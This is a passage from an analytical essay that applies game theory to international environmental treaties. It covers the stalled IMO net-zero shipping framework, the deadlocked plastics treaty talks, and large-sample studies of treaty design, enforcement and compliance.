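In August 2025 four members of the American cabinet issued a joint statement rejecting the framework and promised to retaliate against countries that supported it (Offshore Energy, *US rejects IMO Net-Zero Framework, vows retaliation against its supporters*). On 10 October, a week before the planned adoption, the government said it was considering visa restrictions and other measures (Mcarthur, 2025, *US Rejects UN’s Global Carbon Tax Proposal*).

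China, the EU and Brazil still openly favoured adoption when the session opened, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*. On the last day, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn, arguing that the IMO could not adopt the framework as "a divided house". S&P Global reports that China, India and Panama, which had supported the framework in April, voted for the delay. Japan, Greece and Cyprus, all large shipowning countries, abstained, while most of the EU voted to continue.

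The October vote is a poor measure of opposition to the framework. Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* points out that some governments voted for delay because of outside pressure, or because they were unsure what each vote would lead to. Also, only parties to the annex could have voted on adoption, but 127 governments voted or abstained in October, at least 19 more than there are parties. Even so, Atchison's report on the session, *IMO* (2025), says it had become clear during the week that neither side had a winning majority.

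The threats could have worked even on governments that wanted the framework. Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *State Department Blocks Global Carbon Tax from International Maritime Organization* describes the October threat as aimed at any country that voted for the framework. Suppose a government would gain 3 if the framework came into force, but would lose 1 to American penalties for voting yes. It should vote yes only if its vote has more than a one in three chance of deciding the outcome. Among a hundred governments the chance is usually far smaller, so it does better to abstain and let others risk the penalties. If enough supporters reason this way, the framework fails even though most governments want it. This is also free-riding, but it happens before adoption, when port inspections can't prevent it.

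### The talks in 2026

American officials now wanted more than delay. E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax* quotes a draft State Department cable, written before the April 2026 meeting, that called for governments "to end consideration" of the framework before discussing anything else. Governments at the meeting kept the framework under consideration, but they could propose new amendments to the text they had approved a year earlier. Observers quoted in Eco-Business' *Global green shipping deal still on course, say advocates* thought slightly more than half of the voting countries wanted the framework. That would be enough for most IMO decisions, but not for adopting an amendment.

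Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, reports that the framework came through a working group in September largely intact. A second working group, in late November, ended without an agreed text. Lasek (2026), in *Conventional Fuels the Only Winner*, reports that supporters offered looser limits in the early years, a "facility" instead of a fund, and a way for shipowners to contribute directly to projects as well as through the fund. In September, the United States had shown some openness to a facility. But several delegations now argued that MARPOL's annex on air pollution could not require any payments.

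The IMO had reserved Friday 4 December for adoption. On Monday of that week it reassigned the day to the regular committee, and no vote took place. Its secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make later work on guidelines and certification harder (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

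Governments agreed only to base further talks on a new outline, which Dominguez told them was "not agreed text". Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes two large changes. The first would replace the two limits with a single limit, which would split into two later. The outline leaves open both the date of the split and the limits themselves. The second, an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq, would let owners who missed the limit invest in projects to clean up shipping instead of paying into the fund. They might earn a return on these investments. A delegate told Carbon Brief that most of the money would then go to profitable projects, and that small islands would benefit last.

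The positions at the end of the meeting were as follows.

| Government or group | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | No mandatory carbon price; a voluntary reward scheme that would also cover liquefied natural gas |
| Saudi Arabia | Owners invest directly in projects to cut emissions |
| EU | A mandatory charge |
| China and Brazil | The framework as the IMO's main tool, though China had voted for delay in 2025 |
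| Pacific island states | A mandatory charge; Tonga objected to parts of the outline, and Tuvalu spoke of going to the International Court of Justice |

Talks resume in spring 2027, with a one-day committee meeting on 8 April. The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions* gives 15 October 2027 as the date the adjourned session could resume. If the rules were adopted that day, they would enter into force in February 2029 at the earliest, and ships would first have to comply in 2030, two years later than planned.

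### Was there a bargain to find?

One reading is that a dispute over terms blocked an agreement that ports could have enforced. The April 2025 vote supports this reading, because 63 governments with very different interests accepted the same package. The later talks also support it, because delegates argued about how many limits to have, who should hold the money and who should choose the projects. According to a UCL summary cited in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026), most of the governments that spoke in November still supported the original design.

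Stricter limits on sulphur and other air pollution from ships in the north-east Atlantic are a closer comparison than the tanker rules. They were also on the agenda of the session that broke up in October 2025, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025), and governments adopted them in the spring of 2026, according to IMO's *MEPC 84th session* (2026). They belong to the same annex of MARPOL as the carbon price, rely on the same ports and also make ships buy more expensive fuel, but they create no fund. The voting rules and the means of enforcement therefore did not by themselves prevent governments from adopting a costly rule. The fund may have made the difference, but the Atlantic limits are also regional, protect the health of people on nearby coasts, and do not threaten the oil trade as a whole.

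The rival explanation is that some governments preferred no agreement to any they could have been offered. This fits the United States well. Its government rejected any mandatory price, tried to end the discussion, and claimed credit in *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax* (Pigott, 2026) for opening talks on alternatives without one. The explanation is less certain for Saudi Arabia, which proposed a way for shipowners to comply. But an oil exporter loses sales if ships change fuel, so it would accept only a rule that came with compensation or was too weak to reduce those sales much. The December outline moves towards a weaker rule. If winning the exporters' votes requires that, the agreement will have little depth.

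Neither reading covers every government. Under the two-thirds rule, the framework did not need American or Saudi consent, so the two countries, which preferred no agreement, could not block it unless others joined them. China, India and Panama had voted for the framework six months earlier, so they had plainly found it acceptable then. Their expected gains may have changed once the United States threatened the framework's supporters. Dominguez's wish for unity then gave the opponents more influence than the voting rules give them.

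The threat of an American double-hull rule gave shipping states a reason to reach an agreement in the tanker talks, whereas in 2025 the United States threatened the countries that wanted one. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of American opposition. It also leaves open whether the framework would enforce itself once adopted. A port that turned away ships for not paying might also face American penalties, and the more ports gave in, the less reason owners would have to pay.

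Supporters could still impose their own rules on ships that use their ports. The EU already has a fuel standard for ships. Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports that the shipowners' chamber wants one set of global rules to replace such measures, so that ships do not pay several times for the same emissions. Without an IMO agreement, shipowners would pay more with each new regional charge, and they might then press their governments to reach one. The charges would put less pressure on a government whose main concern is selling oil.

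## The plastics treaty negotiations

In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly set up a committee to write a legally binding treaty on plastic pollution that would address the "full life cycle of plastic". The committee still had no agreed text in December 2026. The governments negotiating the treaty have never settled whether they may vote on it, whereas under the IMO's rules two thirds of the voting governments could have adopted the shipping charge over the objections of the rest.

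The world has made about 10 billion tonnes of plastic since the 1950s, and more than 8 billion tonnes of it are now waste, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025). Between 10 and 15 million tonnes leak into the sea each year.

### Waste or production

Almost all new plastic comes from petrochemicals, so a limit on plastic production would reduce sales of oil and gas. *Breaking the Deadlock* (Boljkovac, 2025) describes a dispute between a "High Ambition Coalition", which wants controls over the whole life cycle of plastic, and a "Like-Minded Group", which wants a treaty about waste management. Eco-Business' *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* reports that petrochemical-producing countries formed the Like-Minded Group in November 2023. The United States began to withdraw its support for production cuts in late 2024. Under President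 Trump it has opposed them and privately pressed other governments to do the same.

The size of the majority depends on the issue. About 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth of plastic production, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. WWF's *After INC-5.2* (2025) records that in Geneva in 2025, Mexico and Switzerland presented lists of products to phase out on behalf of 85 countries, and Britain and Chile proposed design rules on behalf of 32. A group of 120 countries wanted the treaty's future parties to be able to vote when they could not reach consensus. The last three figures count sponsors, so they may understate support.

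Governments had planned to finish in Busan, South Korea, in December 2024, but left with every line of the draft still in dispute. They tried again in Geneva in August 2025. Two days before the end, the committee's chair, Luis Vayas of Ecuador, circulated a shorter draft. It had no article on production, made action on plastic products voluntary and dropped the references to harmful chemicals. Dozens of delegations objected, although India called it a "good enough" starting point. Panama said accepting such a text would be "fatal", according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Geneva's Fractured Final Hours*.

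Vayas issued a revised draft at 12:48 a.m. on the last day. Norway found it more balanced, but the Arab Group rejected it, and Nigeria objected that it included global caps on production. Kuwait, speaking for the Like-Minded Group, complained that neither draft reflected the group's views. The session ended that morning without a treaty, and Vayas resigned in October.

His successor, Julio Cordano of Chile, spent 2026 in informal talks with heads of delegation, including meetings in Nairobi and Bangkok. He also wrote an "aid to negotiations", a set of possible treaty articles that governments have not adopted as their draft. The latest version includes optional wording that would exclude from the treaty either all production of primary plastics or only the amount produced. CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026) reports that Cordano thinks governments could reach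 a deal when formal talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

### Several games in one treaty

The table sorts the main parts of the treaty by the game each most resembles. The last column draws on *A Gut Punch*, a statement by the American campaign group Ocean Conservancy that describes Cordano's latest text. Negotiators put brackets around wording they have not agreed on.

| Part of the treaty | Closest game | Cordano's latest text |
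|---|---|---|
| Product design | Coordination on a standard | Each country takes "appropriate measures"; common guidance may follow |
| Products and chemicals to phase out | Battle of the sexes | Harmful chemicals appear only as a bracketed criterion for identifying problem products |
| Production limits | Bargaining over losses, then a prisoners' dilemma | Optional wording excludes them |
| Finance | Bargaining over shares | A new fund, in brackets |
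| Leakage into the sea | Prisoners' dilemma | Countries limit releases of microplastics "as appropriate" |

A company that sells packaging in twenty countries would rather meet one design standard than twenty, and recyclers can sort waste more cheaply if products are alike. So once several large markets share a standard, other countries have a reason to adopt it. Lists of banned products work similarly, but a country whose factories make a listed product will want a different list.

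In Geneva, delegates came closest to agreement on products when they discussed national measures. Some questioned the point of a clause allowing governments to do what they could already do. Such a clause would have no depth and would lose the gain from coordination, because manufacturers would still face a different product list in each country.

Production limits are much harder to agree on and enforce. Suppose the world makes 100 units of new plastic and governments agree to make only 80. They then have to divide the cut of 20. Quotas based on past output would favour established producers, while quotas based on population would favour India. Even after governments agreed on quotas, the limit would raise the price of plastic, so each producer would gain by exceeding its quota. Oil exporters also have no comparable replacement to sell, unlike the companies that made CFCs.

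Governments split along different lines over finance. Developing countries want a new fund with regular contributions from developed countries, which prefer existing funds, voluntary payments and private investment. A proposal that "parties with a capacity" should also pay could turn some developing countries into donors, and several objected to paying "just because we have plastic industries". Delegates still welcomed a simplified text on finance as a basis for detailed negotiation, and they did not get that far on product design. The difference between bargaining and coordination games alone would suggest more progress on product design than on finance. But money is easier to divide than a list of products, and the delegates had not yet discussed amounts.

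Keeping waste out of the sea is a public good. Suppose collecting a load of waste costs a country 4 and is worth 3 to its own people and 5 to people on other coasts. The country will not collect the waste without outside payment, but any payment above 1 would make collection worthwhile. Because cleaner streets and rivers provide much of the benefit locally, fairly small payments could achieve a lot. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–29 April 2024* (2024) lists waste management among the areas of convergence at the Ottawa session. Promises about waste are also easy to make because they are hard to check or enforce. Few people can tell which country a bottle on a beach came from, and the compliance committee in the Busan draft would have had no power to punish.

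### A veto that nobody agreed to

Rule 38 in UNEP's *Draft rules of procedure for the work of the intergovernmental negotiating committee* (2024) requires members to seek consensus and, if they fail, allows a decision "as a last resort" by a two-thirds majority of those voting. In Paris in 2023, Saudi Arabia refused to continue until the committee marked this rule as disputed. Dawn's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* reports that Iran, India, Brazil and China supported the challenge. Renewable Matter's *Global Plastics Treaty, the second round of negotiations* credits Brazil with the compromise that let talks begin. The committee applies its rules provisionally, and if anyone invokes the voting rule, members will "recall this lack of agreement".

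The committee neither adopted the voting rule nor deleted it. In practice every government has a veto, because a treaty adopted by a vote would start with a dispute over whether the vote was valid.

Members do vote on who runs the committee. In February 2026, Saudi Arabia wanted them to choose the new chair by consensus, while more than twenty countries wanted an immediate secret ballot. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 7 February 2026* (2026) reports that Cordano won the second round by 92 votes to 53, and that Argentina asked others not to treat the ballot as a precedent. The result is a poor guide to how a vote on the treaty would go, because the runner-up, Cheikh Ndiaye Sylla of Senegal, also defends the full life cycle mandate.

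IPEN, a network of groups that campaign against pollutants, cites members and observers who see reliance on consensus as the main barrier to a treaty. But voting would not guarantee a strong treaty. Adopting a text would take two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. If 120 of the 183 states in Geneva voted for a text, it would pass as long as at least three of the other 63 abstained. The 100 or so countries that want action on production would need about 33 of the other 83 to abstain.

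A simple example shows how the veto affects the bargaining. It compares two states' payoffs under three possible treaties with their payoffs under no treaty, which are both 0.

| Treaty | Ambitious state | Petrochemical exporter |
|---|---|---|
| Waste only | 1 | 1 |
| Waste, products and chemicals | 4 | −1 |
| All of these and production limits | 7 | −5 |

Under consensus, only the waste treaty can pass. The exporter can insist on that treaty with little risk, because if talks fail it loses only a gain of 1 and keeps selling plastic. In the Nash demand game, players limit their demands for fear of losing everything, but that fear has little effect on a player whose share is already small.

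The ambitious state may still refuse a waste treaty. Leaving aside any harm from delay, it should hold out if that gives it a better than 25 percent chance of getting the middle treaty. Its choice also depends on how the parties could change the treaty later. Suppose they could amend it by vote, with an even chance of turning the waste treaty into the middle one. The waste treaty would then be worth 2.5 to the ambitious state, which should hold out only if its chance of success were above 62.5 percent. But the waste treaty would be worth 0 to the exporter, the same as no treaty. This helps explain why the 120 countries wanted future parties to be able to vote, and why others resisted.

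A weak treaty is therefore a much better starting point if it includes a way to strengthen it. The parties would also need to know how much plastic the world makes. Packaging Insights' *New UN Global Plastics Treaty document omits accountability mechanisms, NGO warns* reports a complaint that the August 2026 version of Cordano's text left out data on production and consumption.

In other treaty negotiations, the possibility of a vote has usually been enough to produce compromise. *Obstructionist Tactics in Decision Making* (2024), a briefing by the campaign group Trash Hero, cites the treaties on mercury and on marine life in the high seas, where negotiators could have voted but generally compromised instead. When the high seas treaty was adopted, one country voiced reservations but chose not to call for a vote. But neither treaty threatened an industry as large as petrochemicals.

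Delay also hurts some countries more than others. Small islands receive waste that other countries let into the sea, and they have little income from plastic to protect. In Fearon's version with private costs, the state that loses more from deadlock gives in first. In Geneva, Fiji's lead negotiator said "we have to compromise on some things", according to Dialogue Earth's *After Geneva, how can the world salvage a plastics deal*. Fiji, Norway and Mexico signalled that they might give up production limits in return for stronger rules on chemicals and products. Cordano's latest text offers a way to exclude production limits but has no separate article on chemicals, so the three countries may give up the limits without getting what they wanted in return.

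### A treaty among willing states

*UN politics won't deliver an ambitious plastics treaty* (Dauvergne and Allan, 2025) proposes that ambitious countries leave the UN talks and write their own treaty, which others could join later. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Back to Basics* (2026) lists such a treaty, modeled on the 1997 treaty banning landmines, as one of three fallbacks if the present talks fail. The other two are taking the matter to the UN General Assembly and adding a plastics protocol to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste.

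A small treaty can grow. Dauvergne and Allan note that 12 countries signed the Antarctic Treaty and that it now has 58 parties. But most of the newcomers gave up little by joining, so the treaty's growth is weak evidence of how countries would act if joining a plastics treaty meant losing export income.

In a plastics treaty, the members' share of the market matters more than their number. Suppose a packaging company earns 10 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, and redesigning all its products would cost 3 cents per dollar. If member countries refuse the old designs, redesigning everything pays only if those countries buy more than 30 percent of the company's output. Judging by their positions in Geneva, the EU, Britain, Canada, Norway, Switzerland and Mexico might all join, and together they would form a large market for consumer goods. A company that exports mainly to Europe could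 easily pass the 30 percent mark, but one that sells mostly in China or the United States would not.

Even a company that exports to Europe might not redesign all its products, because it can make one bottle for Europe and a cheaper one for customers at home. A tanker, by contrast, has the same ballast tanks in every port. A company can also meet the treaty members' standard without its government joining, so shared product rules could spread through trade while membership stayed small.

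Members would probably have to restrict trade with outsiders to make joining worthwhile for governments, as the parties to the ozone treaty did. The threat would be much less credible for plastics, because most traded goods contain plastic or are wrapped in it, and China, the largest producer, could well be outside. Dauvergne and Allan themselves say that the coalition would not want to alienate China, India or Brazil. Trade measures are already contentious in the UN talks, where Kuwait warned against turning an environmental treaty into a trade treaty.

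Partial membership would weaken production limits more than other measures. If members buy 40 percent of the world's plastic and cut their use by a quarter, world use falls by at most 10 percent. Lower prices would then lead outsiders to buy more, and if their extra purchases offset half of the cut, world use would fall by only 5 percent. If members limited their own production but not their use, imports could replace nearly all of the lost production.

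The proposal may be more useful as a threat. Suppose the middle treaty in the example would still be worth 3 to the ambitious state without the exporter, and the exporter would lose 2 in sales by staying outside. The ambitious state would no longer accept a waste treaty worth 1, and the exporter would do better to join the middle treaty and lose only 1. But the threat works only if the exporter believes the others would go ahead without it. By December 2026, Cordano was still trying to write a text that every government could accept.

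### What Nairobi would test

Colombia said in Geneva that a few states "simply do not want an agreement". Australia said that governments' red lines were incompatible, which could happen even if those governments all wanted a treaty on their own terms. The two explanations are hard to tell apart while talks continue, because a government can refuse every draft whether it wants better terms or no treaty.

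If governments drop production limits at the March 2027 session and the Like-Minded Group then accepts common rules on products and chemicals, that would suggest the deadlock was largely a dispute over terms. If the group still accepts only waste management, the ambitious countries will have to choose between a shallow treaty and a separate treaty among themselves. It will not be clear whether a common product standard would be self-enforcing, or whether countries would keep promises about waste, until a treaty has been in force for some years.

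## What large samples of treaties show

Governments bring hundreds of treaties into force every year, most of them far less contentious than the one on plastics. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of a 2016 book by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, counts 500 new international agreements in 2013. By comparing many treaties, researchers can check whether patterns from a few famous cases hold more widely. They have learned a good deal about how governments write treaties but less about which games governments are playing, because more than one game can usually explain a treaty's text and its compliance record.

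### What a good compliance record means

Governments mostly do what their treaties require. In the early 1990s Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, leading members of the managerial school, took this as evidence that penalties matter little. They argued that governments seldom break a treaty on purpose, and that violations happen because the wording is ambiguous, a government lacks the means to comply, or social and economic conditions change. As remedies, they favoured better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing. They also thought retaliation was risky, since a government that punishes a minor violation may later need the violator's support.

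Downs and colleagues accepted the compliance record but rejected the conclusion drawn from it. They imagined a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect the parties to break.

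In a trade example, two countries each charge a tariff of 100 percent if they have no treaty. To sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent, each need only threaten to suspend it for two periods after a violation. Deeper cuts require longer punishments, and even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. If governments cannot punish each other, they will sign shallow treaties and comply with them.

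A high average compliance rate can also hide frequent violations of the treaties that need enforcement most. Suppose that 80 of 100 treaties are coordination games and governments break 1 percent of them, while the other 20 are prisoners' dilemmas and governments break 20 percent of those. Governments then keep about 95 percent of all the treaties, but prisoners' dilemmas account for five sixths of the violations.

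For this reason Downs and colleagues examined violations as well as compliance, and found some that were plainly deliberate. For example, under the naval treaty the major powers signed after the First World War, Japan and Italy each built a cruiser 20 percent larger than announced. Neither ambiguous wording nor a lack of means explains the extra size.

They also found that many treaties that states complied with required little of them. The second Strategic Arms Limitation treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. In trade, enforcement grew stronger as the rules became more demanding. Under the old trade agreement, either side in a dispute could block a ruling, but the World Trade Organization authorizes retaliation unless its members agree not to.

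Some evidence counts against this. Three later arms treaties had no provisions for enforcement, although one of them cut strategic launchers by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent. Downs and colleagues concede that deep treaties without enforcement exist, but suspect that these three were shallower than they look, because the Soviet system was collapsing anyway. That is plausible, but it makes their theory hard to refute. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a treaty, so it is nearly always possible to argue that a well-kept treaty was shallow.

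### Sorting treaties by the problem they address

Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations registry, 43 of them environmental. As Koremenos and Hong (2012) explain in *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, she and a trained student looked at each agreement's main goals and researched its background, then judged which problems had been severe. Other coders recorded the treaty's provisions separately, so that the provisions would not influence the judgment about the problems.

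An agreement has an enforcement problem if the parties have strong incentives to cheat, as in a prisoners' dilemma. It has a distribution problem if they strongly prefer different versions of the agreement, as in battle of the sexes. It has a coordination problem if they benefit from cooperating only when they all settle on exactly one outcome. One agreement can have several of these problems.

*The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009) gives the example of a 1974 agreement between Denmark and Sweden on pollution in the Øresund, the strait between them. The coders recorded an enforcement problem, because towns and factories could save money by treating less wastewater, and uncertainty about behaviour, because nobody could see most of the discharges.

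The table shows the percentage of agreements in each field that had each problem.

| | Economics | Environment | Human rights | Security | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 37 | 40 | 27 | 26 | 33 |
| Distribution | 18 | 19 | 56 | 26 | 27 |
| Coordination | 30 | 14 | 5 | 45 | 26 |
| Both distribution and coordination | 18 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| Neither distribution nor coordination | 70 | 72 | 44 | 34 | 58 |

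All of the economic agreements with a distribution problem also had a coordination problem. Only six of the environmental agreements had a coordination problem, and two of those also had a distribution problem. Incentives to cheat were much more common.

These figures imply that at most 19 percent of the environmental agreements were coded as having both a distribution and an enforcement problem. That may not contradict Fearon's view that nearly every issue involves both bargaining and enforcement, because the coders recorded only severe problems, and a dispute over terms may look mild once governments have settled it. Many agreements in the sample are also modest projects, such as sharing scientific information, that give governments little to dispute.

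The 14 percent figure for coordination is not an estimate of how many environmental treaties are self-enforcing, because the coders' definition doesn't depend on whether an agreement enforces itself. They counted nuclear arms treaties as coordination because a state that disarms more than its rival could be worse off than with no treaty. Koremenos and Hong also put an agreement on coffee export quotas in this category, since overselling by one country can ruin the price for all. Yet each exporter gains by selling more than its quota, which is why Stein used the same agreement as an example of a problem that needs enforcement.

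The environmental sample is also small. In 2009, when it contained 25 agreements from before 1987, Koremenos reported an enforcement problem in 20 percent of them. That share doubled after she added 18 more agreements. Unless the coders revised their earlier judgments, 12 of those 18 had an enforcement problem. Governments may have taken on harder problems in later years, but with so few treaties the increase could partly be due to chance.

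### Which provisions go with which problem

Treaties with a coordination problem had about six times the odds of falling into a more precise category as treaties with only a distribution problem. Vague wording lets governments that disagree about a norm sign the same text, but it does not help when they all have to do the same thing. Thirty percent of the environmental agreements were vague, compared with 17 percent of the whole sample.

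Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, found that an enforcement problem, where the parties have reason to cheat, raised the probability of a punishment provision by 30 percentage points on average. Treaties between two states were less likely to have one, perhaps because two states can retaliate without a formal procedure.

Environmental treaties hardly fit this pattern. Of the 43, 17 had an enforcement problem but only four provided for any punishment, so at least 13 of the 17 had no punishment provision. For a multilateral environmental treaty with no other serious problem, the statistical model implies that an enforcement problem raises the chance of a punishment provision from about 2 percent to 13 percent. For economic treaties, the increase is 36 percentage points.

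Koremenos argues that governments sometimes leave penalties out on purpose and expect to punish violations informally, as with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Her model identified 14 agreements that should have had penalties but did not. Only one was environmental, a 1940 convention on nature and wildlife in the Americas. But the model adjusts separately for the generally low rate of penalties in environmental treaties, so it cannot explain that low rate. Governments may punish violations informally, may have failed to agree on penalties, or may have kept the treaties too shallow to need any.

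The data also fit poorly with the managerial school. Only six of the 234 agreements offered help to parties that might struggle to comply, though three of those were environmental. Governments can also give such help without writing it into a treaty, so this count may understate how common it is.

Such coding can miss penalties on countries outside a treaty. The Montreal Protocol, one of those three treaties, is coded as providing assistance but no punishment, because the coders were looking for ways to make parties comply. Its best-known penalty, the trade restrictions, applied to countries that had not joined.

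*(Re)discovering the continent* argues that without suitable provisions, states will break a treaty on a problem that resembles a prisoners' dilemma, and often will not even ratify it. The match between problems and provisions supports the idea that negotiators share this view. It does not show that the provisions work, because the coders recorded what treaties say, not what governments did afterwards.

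### Do deeper treaties have fewer members?

Economists have often expected an environmental treaty to be either narrow or shallow. Neumayer (2001) explains why in *How regime theory and the economic theory of international environmental cooperation*. If members can punish a free-rider only by polluting more themselves, a grim trigger like the one in Fearon's model is not credible, because once someone has cheated, all the parties would gain by forgiving the cheater and starting again. Members can therefore threaten only mild punishments, which deter only small temptations to cheat. The problem is worst where cuts are both valuable and expensive, as with greenhouse gases.

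Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the trade-off on more than 200 global environmental treaties concluded since 1950. They measured depth by several design features, including how specific a treaty's obligations are and whether it provides for monitoring and enforcement. Treaties with more specific obligations had fewer members, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not reduce membership. Treaties that offered assistance had considerably more members, and provisions for settling disputes also seemed to attract members. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that governments do not always have to weaken a treaty to get more countries to join.

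The result for specific obligations may be fragile, because it was small and statistically insignificant in an earlier version of the analysis. A treaty's design is also different from its depth, meaning how far it changes policy. Russia's limit under Kyoto, for example, was specific but required no emissions cuts. A treaty can likewise have an elaborate compliance procedure that no member expects to face. The study is good evidence that enforcement clauses alone do not deter countries from joining, but weaker evidence about enforcement combined with expensive obligations.

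Restrictions on trade and other business may help a treaty grow. In a study of 647 multilateral environmental agreements, those restricting economic activities later had more amendments and more new members. This fits the history of the ozone treaty, where exporters had reason to fear exclusion. But governments may also write such restrictions mainly into treaties they already expect to expand.

Even where the trade-off exists, a broad and shallow treaty can be better than a narrow and deep one. In *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021) let members put a lower weight on one another's gains, as in Harstad's model of the Paris Agreement, and also examine how long the treaty will last. The looser agreement again attracts more members, and it produces more total welfare even though it ends sooner.

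This model, like Harstad's, assumes identical countries. The record of climate treaties cannot settle the matter because, as Harstad points out, Kyoto and Paris are the only two global climate agreements, which is too few to learn much from.

### Do penalties make treaties work better?

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of whether treaties achieve their aims and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. For other kinds, an enforcement mechanism was the only design feature that seemed able to make a treaty more effective.

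This supports Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, but it is limited evidence about environmental treaties because the finding on enforcement also covers treaties on human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security. If as few environmental treaties have penalties as Koremenos's sample suggests, researchers have few cases to compare. Governments may also accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply, which would make penalties look more effective than they are.

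Another difficulty is that many studies compare a treaty's members with non-members, but an environmental treaty can change what both do. The ozone treaty, for example, created a market for substitutes that non-members could also buy. Comparing the two groups would then understate what the treaty achieved.

### Why the game is hard to identify

If everyone keeps a treaty that has no penalties, the parties may be playing a coordination game. They may also be in a prisoners' dilemma that the treaty barely addresses, or fear retaliation that the text does not mention. To tell which, a researcher must know what a government would gain by breaking the treaty. Governments rarely reveal this except through their choices, which are what the researcher wants to explain. Downs and colleagues thought that estimating the character of all possible treaties would be "hopelessly circular", so they tested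 what each theory implied instead. Koremenos acknowledges that her coders had to infer the problem from the agreement, and considers this unavoidable in a large random sample. Using separate coders for problems and provisions reduces the risk of circular reasoning but does not remove it.

Failed negotiations are missing from the data. The United Nations registry contains no plastics treaty and no carbon price for shipping, for example. Suppose governments negotiate over 60 problems that are mostly about coordination and 40 that involve a serious conflict over terms. If they agree on 90 percent of the coordination problems and 25 percent of the serious conflicts, they will sign 54 treaties on the former and 10 on the latter. Serious conflicts would then make up 40 percent of the negotiations but only 16 percent of the treaties.

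Governments also avoid some negotiations from the start, for the reasons Fearon gave. This may help explain why severe uncertainty about what the other parties wanted appeared in only 2 percent of the environmental agreements in the sample and in none of the economic ones. Koremenos suggests that preferences may be clear in these fields, or that uncertainty about them may be too great an obstacle to cooperation. If the second explanation is right, governments were least likely to reach a treaty when they bluffed hardest about how little they needed one.

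Even for treaties that exist, researchers have to estimate what governments would have done without them. Neumayer describes how James Murdoch and Todd Sandler tried to do this for the ozone treaty. They found that countries' cuts in CFCs before the treaty took effect matched what a model predicted for countries acting alone, and suggested that the treaty might be mostly symbolic. But governments and companies that expect a treaty may start cutting early, which would make those cuts partly an effect of the treaty. The finding also concerns the first limits, which were much weaker than the later ones.

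Comparisons within a single treaty, such as Mitchell's between the two kinds of tanker rules, avoid some of these problems, but few treaties allow them. Mitchell's comparison also explains only why owners complied with the equipment rules, not why governments were able to agree on them.
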